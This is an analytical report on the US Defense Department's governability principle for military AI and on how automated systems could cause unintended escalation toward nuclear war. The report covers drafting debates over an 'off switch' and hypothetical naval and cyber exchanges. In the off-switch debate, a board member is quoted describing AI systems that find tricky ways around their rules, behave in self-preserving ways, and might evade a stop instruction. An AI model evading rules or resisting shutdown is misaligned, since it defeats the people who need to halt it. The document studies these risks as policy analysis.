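# Governability of Military AI and the Prevention of Unintended Escalation in a Nuclear Crisis

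## Escalation, nuclear command and the military uses of AI

An AI system is governable if people can detect unintended behaviour and then disengage or deactivate the system. Disengaging means breaking off a particular action, such as a drone's attack run, while deactivating means switching off the whole system. Governability is one of several principles for the responsible military use of AI. Arms control specialists singled it out in 2019 because it affects whether commanders can keep a crisis from growing into a war, or a war from turning nuclear, against their wishes. Much also depends on how conflicts grow and who has the authority to halt which actions.

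### How conflicts escalate

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as crossing a significant threshold. A single missile fired into a neutral country can therefore escalate a war more than a thousand extra shells on an existing front. Thresholds are subjective, and the two sides often hold different ones. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2025) describes nuclear escalation as the growth of a conventional conflict past such thresholds until someone uses nuclear weapons. It follows the usual division of escalation into deliberate, inadvertent and accidental.

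A government escalates deliberately when it knows that it is intensifying a conflict and expects to gain by it. Germany did this in 1917, when it let its submarines attack merchant shipping without restriction, hoping to cripple the British war economy. It knew that this might bring the United States into the war, but misjudged how soon.

Inadvertent escalation also starts with a deliberate act, but the other side sees the act as crossing a threshold that the actor did not see or did not mean to cross. In the autumn of 1950, United Nations forces under American command drove into North Korea. Washington considered the chance that China would intervene and dismissed it, and Beijing's attempts to signal its intentions were too subtle. China sent in its army, and the war went on for more than two years. Later research in Chinese records suggests that Beijing was provoked when UN forces crossed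 the 38th parallel, the old dividing line between the two Koreas. Historians had long assumed that the provocation was the later advance towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border.

Accidental escalation comes from an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction, a misidentified target or an unauthorised strike. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities through the winter. Every step after the initial accident was a choice. This mix is common enough that the three labels describe single steps better than whole crises.

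"Unintended escalation" covers both inadvertent and accidental escalation. Threats of retaliation may deter a government from escalating on purpose, but they cannot prevent accidents such as navigation errors. Reducing the risk from accidents requires reliable equipment, trained crews and some means of stopping a system that has gone wrong. Governability applies most directly to accidents and helps less with inadvertent escalation, where the system may be doing exactly what its designers and operators want and the danger lies in how an adversary interprets its actions. With no misbehaviour to detect, a commander who can halt the system may see no reason to do so.

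The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) cautions that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a fair objection to the idea that states stumble from peace into war, but it applies less to a case like Korea, where the war had already begun and the question was how far it would spread.

### Who can order what

"Commander" can mean anyone from a lieutenant to a president. Titles and powers differ between countries, but four levels recur.

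| Level | Typical post | What this person may order |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The crew member at the controls of a drone, radar or air-defence battery | Approve, hold or abort a single engagement, within the rules of engagement |
| Unit commander | A ship's captain, or the head of a battery or squadron | Open or cease fire for the unit, defend it against attack, shut down its equipment |
| Theatre commander | The senior officer over all forces in a region | Direct the campaign within limits that political leaders set; suspend a type of system across the region |
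| Head of state | A president or equivalent, with advisers | Start, widen or end hostilities; in some countries, authorise nuclear use alone |

Knowledge and authority are held at different levels of command. An operator may be the first to see that a machine is not working as intended but not know that its target matters politically, while a head of state who knows the politics may not know the machine exists. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US forces followed standing procedures that were unfamiliar to the country's leaders, some of which could have led to fighting.

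Nuclear weapons are the exception to delegated authority. In the United States, only the president can order their use. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may ask for military advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must obey lawful orders from a competent authority. If they doubt that an order is lawful, this is more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start Nuclear War* that sole authority is also a safeguard because it prevents a rogue commander or a mistake in a missile silo from causing a launch.

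SIPRI lists Russia and the United States among the states where one leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and notes that China may require the consent of a collective body. This difference affects how many people could question a machine's output before an order went out.

### What nuclear command has to do

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, links, command posts and procedures by which leaders receive warning and direct nuclear forces. In a US emergency, on the Congressional Research Service's account, the work runs roughly as follows:

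1. Detect: sensors such as satellites and radars register a launch or some other anomalous event.
2. Assess: military staff judge whether an attack is really under way, and what kind.
3. Confer: the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders, who describe the threat and explain the options. The president may also consult allies.
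4. Order: the president picks a prepared plan or, if there is time, asks for another. Codes on a card that the president carries prove who is speaking, and the order goes to the Pentagon and to US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces.
5. Execute: STRATCOM passes the order on and readies the weapons that the chosen plan requires.

NC3 must respond instantly when the president orders the use of nuclear weapons, but it must also prevent any accidental or unauthorised use. American doctrine also gives it peacetime functions, including planning and maintaining forces. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists these functions, the last of which, "force direction", includes launching weapons, disabling them and ending nuclear operations.

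Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has no clear boundary, and countries define it differently. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, writes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that far more ordinary military networks feed into them or could. In China, the term refers mainly to software for command-and-control systems, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025). A promise to keep AI out of NC3 would therefore mean different things in the United States and China.

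### In the loop and on the loop

When an automated system has a human *in* the loop, someone must approve each action. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while someone supervises and can stop it. If the person does nothing, the system proceeds only in the second case. Having a human on the loop therefore depends entirely on governability, because a supervisor cannot intervene without a working means of stopping the system.

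States use both phrases freely, but Su and colleagues find no shared definition of either. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, shows that having a human in the loop may guarantee little. If software handles everything from the raw sensor data to a confident recommendation, the national leader who then decides is in the loop but has no information except what the software supplied. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Lin adds that official commitments clearly cover the launch decision but leave it uncertain whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early warning.

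### Where armed forces use AI

Whether nuclear systems already contain AI depends partly on how one defines AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) states that automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades. Present concern centres on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Lin observes that machine learning is another way of programming a computer, so it could appear wherever nuclear forces use computers, and that the public does not know how any particular country uses it in nuclear command. The military uses of AI fall into four groups, which differ greatly in how directly they affect a nuclear decision.

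Autonomous weapons, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, and many weapons now have some of that ability. SIPRI reports that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. "AI-enabled" is a looser term than "autonomous", since software may guide a drone to a target that a person chose. These drones are conventional weapons, but they have struck parts of Russia's nuclear force. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine names uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. The link between autonomy and nuclear weapons is more direct in Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that would reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.

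AI's role in cyber operations is harder to assess because governments disclose little about their offensive operations. There is some evidence on defensive uses. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that the Pentagon gives nuclear applications lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, but that efforts to bring AI into the cybersecurity of NC3 continue. That puts AI inside the nuclear network, though far from the launch order. On offensive uses, the literature offers scenarios. In one from SIPRI, a state uses AI in a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear weapons, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

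Military use of AI has spread furthest in warning and intelligence analysis. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017, and its best-known descendant is the Maven Smart System, a data-analysis platform from Palantir. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official cited in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps is widening access, and an expanded licence took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The department's AI chief says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Consolidation on that scale probably reduces governability, because commanders have fewer independent systems against which to check a mistaken picture, and few would willingly switch off the one on which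 everyone depends.

The Pentagon has also used AI in war this year, chiefly to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran, according to Scharre and Depp. A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has drawn criticism of the Pentagon's push for AI targeting. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites a Ukrainian drone developer who saw in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This is an outsider's judgement and does not establish that software chose the target.

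None of this is nuclear equipment, but Shanahan worries that it influences nuclear decisions indirectly: an image-recognition model in Maven shapes an intelligence assessment, the assessment shapes a briefing, and the leader who hears the briefing does not know that AI was involved.

Planning and advice are the uses closest to the decision itself, since they belong to the step where leaders confer. Software for these tasks is usually called a decision-support system. SIPRI distinguishes systems that describe a situation, predict what will happen next or recommend a course of action. In June, Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reported on a tool that falls well within the last category. It relies on software agents, which are programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own, and Tucker notes persistent concerns about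 their power and governance.

STRATCOM's leaders want AI too. Its commander, Correll, says in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly, for purposes including command and control, will have a "possibly existential advantage", though he also wants to preserve human judgement. The same article quotes his predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, telling the Senate that STRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. In 2025, however, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. His statement is compatible with Cotton's only if helping people decide faster does not count as part of the decision procedure.

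### How a conventional system can matter in a nuclear crisis

Lin thinks a nuclear war is much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to begin with a nuclear strike. A battlefield system can contribute to this escalation by distorting what its own side's leaders believe, as in Shanahan's example, or by doing something that alarms the adversary. The second is a real risk because nuclear and conventional forces often share sensors, links and bases.

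A unit commander could send a group of drones to destroy air-defence radars, and their software could classify as a valid target a radar that also helps detect incoming nuclear missiles. If the drones hit it, the operator would see a successful strike. The theatre commander's staff might recognise the site if they had the right intelligence and someone told them in time. The other side's leaders would have lost part of their warning network in the middle of a war, and with missile flight times of half an hour or less, they might not wait for an explanation. An order to disengage could still save the next radar on the list, but the other side would have no way of knowing about the order.

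## What the governability principle says and why arms control specialists care

The governability principle dates from October 2019, when the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the US secretary of defence, proposed five principles for the military use of AI. The Pentagon adopted all five in February 2020 but changed the wording. The sentence on governability went through three versions, and the last no longer includes the reference to escalation that had made arms control specialists interested in it.

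### The board and its five principles

Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, traces the board's ethical principles to a revolt at Google over Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the company's work on the project, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The Pentagon needed Silicon Valley's engineers and feared further resistance, so in 2018 Jim Mattis, then secretary of defence, asked the board, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, for a set of ethical principles.

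The board spent 15 months on the task. By the account in the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, it consulted more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments. It also tried out the principles in a table-top exercise and a classified "red team" session, where participants look for weaknesses in a proposal. The members started from 25 candidates, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check*, and kept five:

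- **Responsible:** people exercise appropriate judgement over AI systems and answer for the results.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people.
- **Traceable:** technical experts understand how a system works and can audit its data, methods and design.
- **Reliable:** each system has a well-defined domain of use (the conditions for which engineers designed and tested it), and the department tests its safety and security within that domain throughout its life.
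- **Governable:** a system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic mechanism can disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves.

The principles cover personnel software as well as weapons, which partly explains why they are so general. The board was optimistic about them. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) reported that board members argued the military had learned to use nuclear power safely on American warships and could learn to use AI safely too. Warship reactors are a fair precedent for careful engineering but a poor one for escalation, because adversaries do not watch a ship's reactor and decide how to respond to it.

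### Three versions of one sentence

The board met at Georgetown University in Washington on 31 October 2019 to vote on the principles and amended the fifth during the meeting. Breaking Defense published both the draft and the new wording. The Department of Defense published the final version on 24 February 2020 in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

| Part of the sentence | Draft, October 2019 | Amended, 31 October 2019 | Adopted, 24 February 2020 |
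|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | "DoD AI systems should be designed and engineered" | unchanged | "The Department will design and engineer AI capabilities" |
| What systems must detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | unchanged | "unintended consequences" |
| Means of stopping | "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation of deployed systems" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" |
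| Behaviour that calls for a stop | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | unchanged | "unintended behavior" |

The Pentagon made the opening firmer by writing what it "will" do. The board had written "should" because it could only advise.

The change from "harm or disruption" to "consequences" widened the first half of the sentence. A note in the longer supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* explains that "harm" here may include damage to the department's own communications, technical infrastructure or ability to make decisions. If an adversary misread an American drone flight and put its missiles on alert, that would certainly be a consequence, though hardly harm or disruption in the board's sense. The wider term is also vaguer, since no test programme can check a system for every unintended consequence.

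The wording on stopping a system changed twice. Read literally, the draft gave the AI systems themselves the power to disengage or deactivate. Breaking Defense took this as a call for military AI to diagnose its own faults, which was beyond the technology of the time. The amendment explicitly allowed for a person to stop the system. The adopted text returned to nearly the same wording as the draft and does not specify who or what stops the system.

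Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven who was by then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the differences to lawyers who wanted language suited to the department. He said the final text kept "the spirit and intent" of the board's proposals, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. He also noted that the traceability principle went further than the board's version by requiring "relevant personnel", and not only technical experts, to understand a system. That is an improvement, but it doesn't bear on shutdown. The board had also wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as their development, deployment and use, but the Pentagon left out "outcomes". The department gave no reason for dropping "escalatory" when it announced the principles.

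### The argument over the off switch

The amendment of 31 October came out of a dispute that the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) call the "off switch question". Seven members, including the computer designer Danny Hillis, did most of the talking. The minutes don't record their arguments, but several members explained their positions in public that day.

Hillis told the meeting that, in his experience of building AI systems, they develop behaviour that their designers struggle to predict. CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown* quotes him as saying that they discover "very tricky ways around the rules I try to put on them". Federal News Network reported that he also called some of this behaviour "kind of self-preserving". He concluded that every system the Pentagon deploys should have a reliable off switch that works automatically or by hand. This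 reasoning is sound but incomplete. If a system can evade the rules in its software, it might also evade an instruction to stop, so someone outside the system needs a way to halt it.

Milo Medin, a Google vice-president, agreed that the Pentagon must be able to turn systems off, but he expected machines to do much of the supervising. He told Breaking Defense that the supervising mechanism need not be intelligent. It could be conventional software with fixed if-then rules, or hardware that makes a particular action impossible. Early fighter aircraft had such a device, a gear that kept the machine gun from firing while a propeller blade was in the way.

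The switch meets half of Hillis's concern because it sits outside the system it controls. But a fixed rule can forbid only what its author foresaw, and Hillis was also worried about behaviour that designers do not foresee. Nobody can specify a rule against alarming a foreign government as simply as a rule against a gun hitting its own propeller.

Medin recalled that Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there", but Medin thought the draft already allowed for a human to intervene. A third member, Michael McQuade of Carnegie Mellon University, stressed that the wording was neutral on whether a person, a simple automatic device or another AI should control the switch. He thought it essential to have a way to detect that a system was doing something it was not meant to do.

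Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* describes the debate as centering on whether systems would have to be slow enough for people to intervene, which would often defeat the purpose of using them. The Defense Innovation Board accepted that people "cannot be 'in the loop' all the time" because of the scale of interactions, the time and the cost. Yet Schmidt told reporters there was a line the military should not cross, which he described as human control and human responsibility.

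Schmidt's position is hard to reconcile with the text that he and his colleagues then approved unanimously. "Human or automated" offers a choice, so a system with an automatic cut-out would comply even if no person could stop it. Hillis got the word he wanted, but not a requirement that a person be able to stop the system. This also limits what the Pentagon gave up when it deleted the phrase four months later. Neither version guarantees that ability, though the board at least told designers to consider it.

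In a crisis, an automatic switch can act within milliseconds, but only on conditions that somebody set in advance. A person operating a manual switch can take account of a ceasefire offer that arrived ten minutes ago, if the system leaves enough time to intervene.

### Weapons that nobody can call back

The Defense Innovation Board did not require that people be able to disable every AI system completely, and explained why in a footnote to the supporting document. It recognised that AI systems might behave in undesirable ways that conventional systems do not, including an adversarial spiral between AI systems similar to a stock market "flash crash". It thought the case for complete disablement was worth discussing. But it noted that the Pentagon already has weapons without AI that it "cannot turn off or call back after a certain point", and that a higher bar for AI "could constrain the Department".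 The board added that fears of AI systems learning to disobey commands were "not unreasonable", and presented the principle as a way to balance the two concerns.

Because the wording is "disengagement or deactivation", either capability is enough. A drone that can abort an attack run but keeps flying afterwards complies, as does one that an operator can only switch off altogether.

The board had heard a similar comparison from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. Niewood (2019), in *MITRE Statement to the Defense Innovation Board's Project on AI Principles*, argued that AI does not fundamentally change how the United States uses advanced weapons, because many existing weapons already choose their own aim points. Tomahawk cruise missiles guide themselves using digital maps, and many air-to-air missiles find their target only when a seeker switches on in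 flight. Niewood was discussing how weapons select targets, not whether anyone can recall them, but both arguments hold that AI should not face a stricter standard than the military already accepts for ordinary weapons.

The comparison is persuasive for an air-to-air missile, which flies briefly towards a fight that a pilot has just chosen to join. It is much weaker for a system that patrols for hours or days, because the political situation can change completely during the patrol and the system may make many decisions after a person last thought about it. The time between the human decision and its effect matters more for keeping a crisis under control than whether the weapon contains AI. The board could have answered its own objection by asking for stronger means of recall for systems that operate unattended for longer.

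The Pentagon's text has no such footnote. Read literally, it commits the department to being able to disengage or deactivate all its AI capabilities, which is more than the board asked for. The lawyers probably did not mean this commitment to cover a missile in its last seconds of flight.

### The Arms Control Association's request

The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, sent the Defense Innovation Board a formal submission on 9 August 2019. The submission, which appears in the board's *Public Comments* (2019), is largely about escalation. The association warned that AI-equipped weapons might hunt for and destroy an adversary's nuclear forces, possibly setting off a nuclear exchange. It also feared that AI systems that interpret attacks and choose countermeasures could cause accidental and uncontrolled escalation, perhaps after an enemy hacked them.

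Its recommendations were much more specific than anything the board adopted:

1. Human operators should exercise practical control over every AI-equipped weapon, and any weapon that loses contact with them should be "automatically disarmed or recalled to base".
2. People should remain fully in control of nuclear command and launch systems. The decision to start a nuclear attack should never pass to an AI system, nor to lower-level officers.
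3. The United States should immediately propose international negotiations on binding rules for human control over both kinds of system.

The association's request about lost contact comes from a concern with crises. Once a weapon can no longer receive messages, its operators cannot give it any later order, including one to cease fire, even if their government has agreed to a truce. The proposal would change the default so that a weapon stops when it loses contact with its operators, instead of carrying on.

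One drawback is that an enemy could disarm the weapon by jamming its radio link, which gives every enemy a reason to jam. "Recalled to base" also works only for weapons that can return, and the board defends weapons that cannot in its footnote. Those would have to be disarmed in flight, which would be possible only if the designers had provided for it.

None of the three versions of the governability principle mentions loss of contact. The amended text comes closest, since its "automated disengagement" would cover the kind of device the association wanted, but it does not require one. The principles do not mention nuclear weapons either. The Defense Innovation Board addressed nuclear command in a footnote to its supporting document, noting serious scepticism about a proposal for an American counterpart to Perimeter, Russia's "dead hand" system for nuclear retaliation. The association had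 asked for rules, but instead of negotiations the board recommended research on subjects including escalatory dynamics, strategic stability and "positive-sum commitments between nations".

### Why this principle and not the other four

Michael Klare brought the governability principle to the attention of arms control specialists in the association's magazine, *Arms Control Today*. He was a senior visiting fellow at the association, and the board lists him among the participants in its consultations, so he was not a detached reporter. His December 2019 article says that these specialists care about this principle in particular because it affects whether commanders can stop a crisis from escalating against their wishes, "especially a potential nuclear crisis".

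Klare does not explain the reasoning behind this sentence, but it can be reconstructed from two aims of arms control, which are to make war less likely and to keep crises controllable. Leaders in a crisis communicate partly through what their forces do and do not do. If one side holds its aircraft back from a border, the other may take this as a sign that its opponent does not want to fight. The signal works only if the forces behave as their leaders intend.

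An AI system that acts outside its instructions breaks this connection. The adversary cannot easily tell whether the act was ordered or was a malfunction. It may retaliate, and the first side must then decide whether to respond to an attack it provoked unintentionally. If a commander can detect the fault and stop the system early, the adversary has less to react to, and the commander's government can more credibly call the incident an accident. When both sides have nuclear weapons, failure could be so destructive that even a small improvement in control is valuable.

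The argument assumes that someone notices the fault, that the system is stopped before the adversary commits itself, and that the danger comes from a fault. The first two assumptions are practical matters that vary by system. The third fails whenever escalation is inadvertent and the system is working properly.

Klare also argues that the other principles matter less here. He wrote in 2019 that traceability and reliability address critics' fears that machines will act incomprehensibly or erratically, and that they call for correcting flaws before a weapon reaches the battlefield. In *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*, Klare (2020) writes that four of the principles deal with bias and with human supervision to find and remove flaws, while only governability addresses the risk of unintended and possibly lethal action by autonomous systems.

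"Only" is too strong. A thoroughly tested system misbehaves less often, so reliability lowers the same risk at an earlier stage. The board also placed its main discussion of escalation under the responsibility principle, where it argued that decision-makers need "off-ramps", or ways to back down. A narrower version of Klare's distinction still holds, because governability is the only principle that requires something a commander can use during a crisis. Testing and documentation happen before the crisis begins, and responsibility determines who answers for the result.

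Klare's 2020 article mistakenly says that under the adopted principle "human operators must possess" the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. The adopted text does not mention human operators. Klare read into it what arms control specialists had asked for, and many other readers probably do the same.

### Whether a duty to allow shutdown covers escalation

On a strict reading, removing "escalatory" did not change the principle's scope. The board's phrase, "unintended escalatory or other behavior", covered all unintended behaviour, so a lawyer could reasonably have struck out the word as redundant.

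An example shows where the strict reading falls short. Suppose a fleet of surveillance drones has software that sends them wherever enemy activity is increasing. If a navigation fault takes a drone across a border, that is unintended behaviour under every version of the principle, and the operators should be able to bring the drone back. In a second incident, activity rises at a missile base and the software sends most of the fleet to watch it, as its designers intended. The enemy sees drones gathering around its missiles and concludes that a strike is coming.

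The drones in the second incident behaved as intended. The board's text might still cover them, since "unintended escalatory behavior" can mean behaviour that escalates a conflict without anyone wanting it to. Under the adopted text, the enemy's alarm is an unintended consequence, which the system should be able to detect and avoid. But that text requires a means of stopping a system only if it shows unintended *behaviour*, so the requirement does not cover these drones.

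It is unclear whether the board meant to cover escalation by systems that work as intended. Brookings identifies the board's chief concern as weapons that do not perform as intended, for example by learning to attack targets that the military has not approved and so escalating a conflict. If so, "escalatory" always referred to a type of malfunction, and the Pentagon's deletion of the word did not change what the principle covered. But the supporting document suggests that the board had a broader concern. In it, the board worried that AI systems could interact with an adversary's systems too fast for leaders to find a way out, which could happen even if the systems on both sides were working perfectly. It suggested safeguards modelled on the circuit breakers that halt stock trading.

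Deleting "escalatory" probably affects the decision to stop a system more than the means of stopping it. A recall command built for navigation faults will also work when a commander wants the drones back for political reasons, so a general duty to allow shutdown does serve arms control to that extent. But that duty gives the commander no reason to issue the recall. If "escalatory" had stayed in the text, a programme manager might have had to ask how an adversary would interpret the system's normal conduct, and to include that question in tests and training. Without the word, the manager need only check that the system meets its specification.

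A wish to promise only what was achievable cannot explain the lawyers' choices, because the Pentagon replaced "harm or disruption" with "unintended consequences", which are at least as hard to predict. The deletion by itself can be defended on the grounds that nobody could have met the fuller requirement. Judging whether an action is escalatory means predicting how a foreign government will see it, which intelligence services often get wrong.

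### The charge of ethics-washing

Some critics doubted that the wording would make any difference. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare and had taken part in the board's consultations, told PBS that the adopted principles might be "a bit of an ethics-washing project", meaning that ethical language can make an activity look acceptable without changing it. She objected in particular to the word "appropriate", which she found open to many interpretations. The responsibility principle requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and the Pentagon largely decides what is appropriate.

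The origins of the principles partly support the charge. By Klare's account, the Pentagon commissioned them after losing Google's cooperation, and Shanahan acknowledged that the principles were helping to win back support from the technology industry. The board also promised, oddly for a set of ethical rules, that its principles would not "restrict the Department's capabilities".

Shanahan replied that the principles were broad on purpose because specific restrictions could become outdated and constrain soldiers: "Tech adapts. Tech evolves." The United States had defended the word "appropriate" on similar grounds in 2016, when it told an international meeting on autonomous weapons that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation. In the U.S. Army's *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*, Shanahan also predicted that the nation that successfully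 puts such principles into practice will lead in AI for many years.

His point about flexibility is reasonable for a document that covers everything from payroll software to missiles. But it is not a reason for the Pentagon to avoid setting a few specific rules for the most dangerous uses, as the Arms Control Association had proposed for nuclear launch. A rule that no AI system may decide to start a nuclear attack would not go out of date when the software improved.

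Suchman's criticism applies less well to governability than to responsibility. The governability principle does not contain the word "appropriate", and an AI system that nobody and nothing could stop after deployment would violate it. Its weak point is the word "unintended". The Pentagon did not say whose intentions count, or how far a system must stray from them before someone has to act. A department that wanted to avoid the duty could define a system's intended behaviour so broadly that almost nothing fell outside it.

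Critics and supporters largely agreed that the principles' effect therefore depended on what the Pentagon did with them. CSIS's *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation* judged the board's proposals good overall but expected them to be difficult to carry out. CNAS's *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019) called them a milestone and said they would need strong leadership and more technical expertise within the department to have an effect. Shanahan said that devising the principles "was the easy part" and that the hard part was understanding where to apply them. He had hired an ethicist for his centre and promised guidance on procurement and technological safeguards.

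In May 2020 Klare observed that this work had barely begun, even as the Pentagon was asking Congress for $800 million for Shanahan's centre and Project Maven. He thought the five principles could do much to reduce the risks if the department fully implemented them. He was harsher later, when the United States promoted its approach to "responsible" military AI abroad. In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate*, he calls principles "nice in theory" but inadequate protection against autonomous weapons that can kill people, and the association's director, Daryl Kimball, repeats its call for international negotiations.

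## How automated forces could escalate by reacting to each other

The Defense Innovation Board worried that opposing AI systems could react to each other in a spiral, which would be inadvertent escalation. One side's system takes an action that its rules allow, and that action triggers a response under the other side's rules. If the systems respond faster than people can review the responses, both governments may end up in a confrontation that neither chose.

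### How an exchange builds up

Each side decides in advance what its system should treat as a threat and how the system should respond, usually without knowing the other side's rules. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) argues that commanders cannot foresee every situation their forces will meet in a disputed area, so some rules will be wrong for the circumstances. Soldiers told to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" can use their judgement when something unexpected happens, and may even disregard guidance that no longer makes sense. An autonomous system follows its programming, so its commander has in effect made the decision beforehand. The paper adds that even the most advanced AI of the time could not understand such broad guidance. Language models can now interpret it, but a commander still cannot be sure how one would apply it in a case that nobody foresaw.

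An exchange between automated forces starts when an ambiguous act, such as a boat coming too close, triggers a response under the rules of one side's system. That response triggers one from the other side's system, which may trigger another. Meanwhile, people must receive reports, work out what is happening, make a decision and send an order back.

Suppose that opposing automated systems take five seconds to make each reply and that the officers in charge need two minutes to intervene. The systems will have exchanged 24 replies by then. If each reply is 10 per cent stronger than the last, the final one will be almost ten times as strong as the act that began the exchange. If each is 10 per cent weaker, the exchange will have nearly died out. In this hypothetical example, speed determines how many replies occur before anyone can intervene, but whether they escalate depends on the systems'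 rules for responding. Discussions of "machine speed" tend to merge these two questions.

Rules for automated military responses could easily favour escalation, because a response meant to defeat a threat usually has to be stronger than the threat. Backing down is harder to automate. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) quotes James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen, who warns that an AI built around predefined goals may overlook chances to de-escalate even when it is not malfunctioning.

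Competition also gives armed forces a motive to remove people from decisions. Some American writers call the end point "hyperwar", and Chinese scholars call it a battlefield "singularity", when combat moves too fast for humans to control. CNAS warns that at that speed an ordinary accident, such as troops firing on their own side, could grow into a catastrophe before people could intervene. It also expects that governments would be reluctant to hand over control but would do so because they believed their rivals were doing the same.

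### An encounter at sea

Uncrewed vehicles have already been involved in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz, according to CNAS. People have directed most such vehicles, but those in the following hypothetical encounter operate without human direction. Two states, Blue and Red, dispute a strait. Blue has a destroyer there with a screen of uncrewed boats, and Red has a frigate that controls uncrewed boats and drones.

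| Time | What happens | The rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A Red boat turns towards the Blue destroyer to read its markings | Identify every vessel in the strait |
| 10 seconds | A Blue boat cuts across its path | Keep unknown craft 500 metres from the destroyer |
| 15 seconds | The Red boat switches on its targeting radar | Track any craft on a collision course |
| 17 seconds | A second Blue boat jams the radar and the Red boat's radio link | Treat a targeting radar as preparation for an attack |
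| 25 seconds | A Red drone sinks the jamming boat | Destroy any jammer that cuts off a Red craft |
| 32 seconds | The Blue destroyer shoots down the drone and fires a missile at the Red frigate | After an attack, strike the attacker and the ship controlling it |

In about half a minute, an attempt to read a ship's markings has led to an attack on a crewed warship. Each rule is defensible by itself, and no software has failed. Blue's captain can truthfully report that Red fired first, and Red's captain can reply that Blue blocked and jammed a boat on a routine patrol. Their governments will probably receive both accounts before anyone compares the rules.

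Either captain could have ended the exchange alone. If Blue's boats had stopped responding at 16 seconds, Red's systems would have had nothing new to react to. But Blue's captain would have had to hold back while a targeting radar was pointed at the boats, without knowing whether an attack was coming. Even with a working off switch, a captain responsible for several hundred sailors has good reason not to take that risk.

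The two governments, not the machines, decide what happens after the missile lands. They can still choose restraint, but people may be dead and the public would be demanding a response.

### An encounter in cyberspace

People are most likely to be absent from an exchange of attacks when the weapons are software. According to an analysis from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, attackers in cyber and electronic warfare will use autonomous systems, so defenders must let machines react too, because waiting for human approval would cause critical delays.

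Suppose Red's software probes the network that schedules supplies for a Blue naval base. Blue's defensive system detects the probe and traces it to a server in Red. Its rules permit it to disable the server, so it sends code that exploits a flaw in a common network-management program. The code copies itself to every machine it can reach that runs the same program. It soon shuts down computers at a Red port, at a hospital in a neutral country and at a relay station that carries missile warnings. Red's system now classifies the damage as a broad attack on national infrastructure, and its rules prescribe a much harsher response to that than to the loss of one server.

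Blue's operators can switch off their own system but not the copies already running on other people's machines. Deactivation therefore comes too late unless the designers limited in advance where the code could spread. Malware can spread widely even without AI. NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, struck Ukraine in 2017 and then disabled computers at companies around the world.

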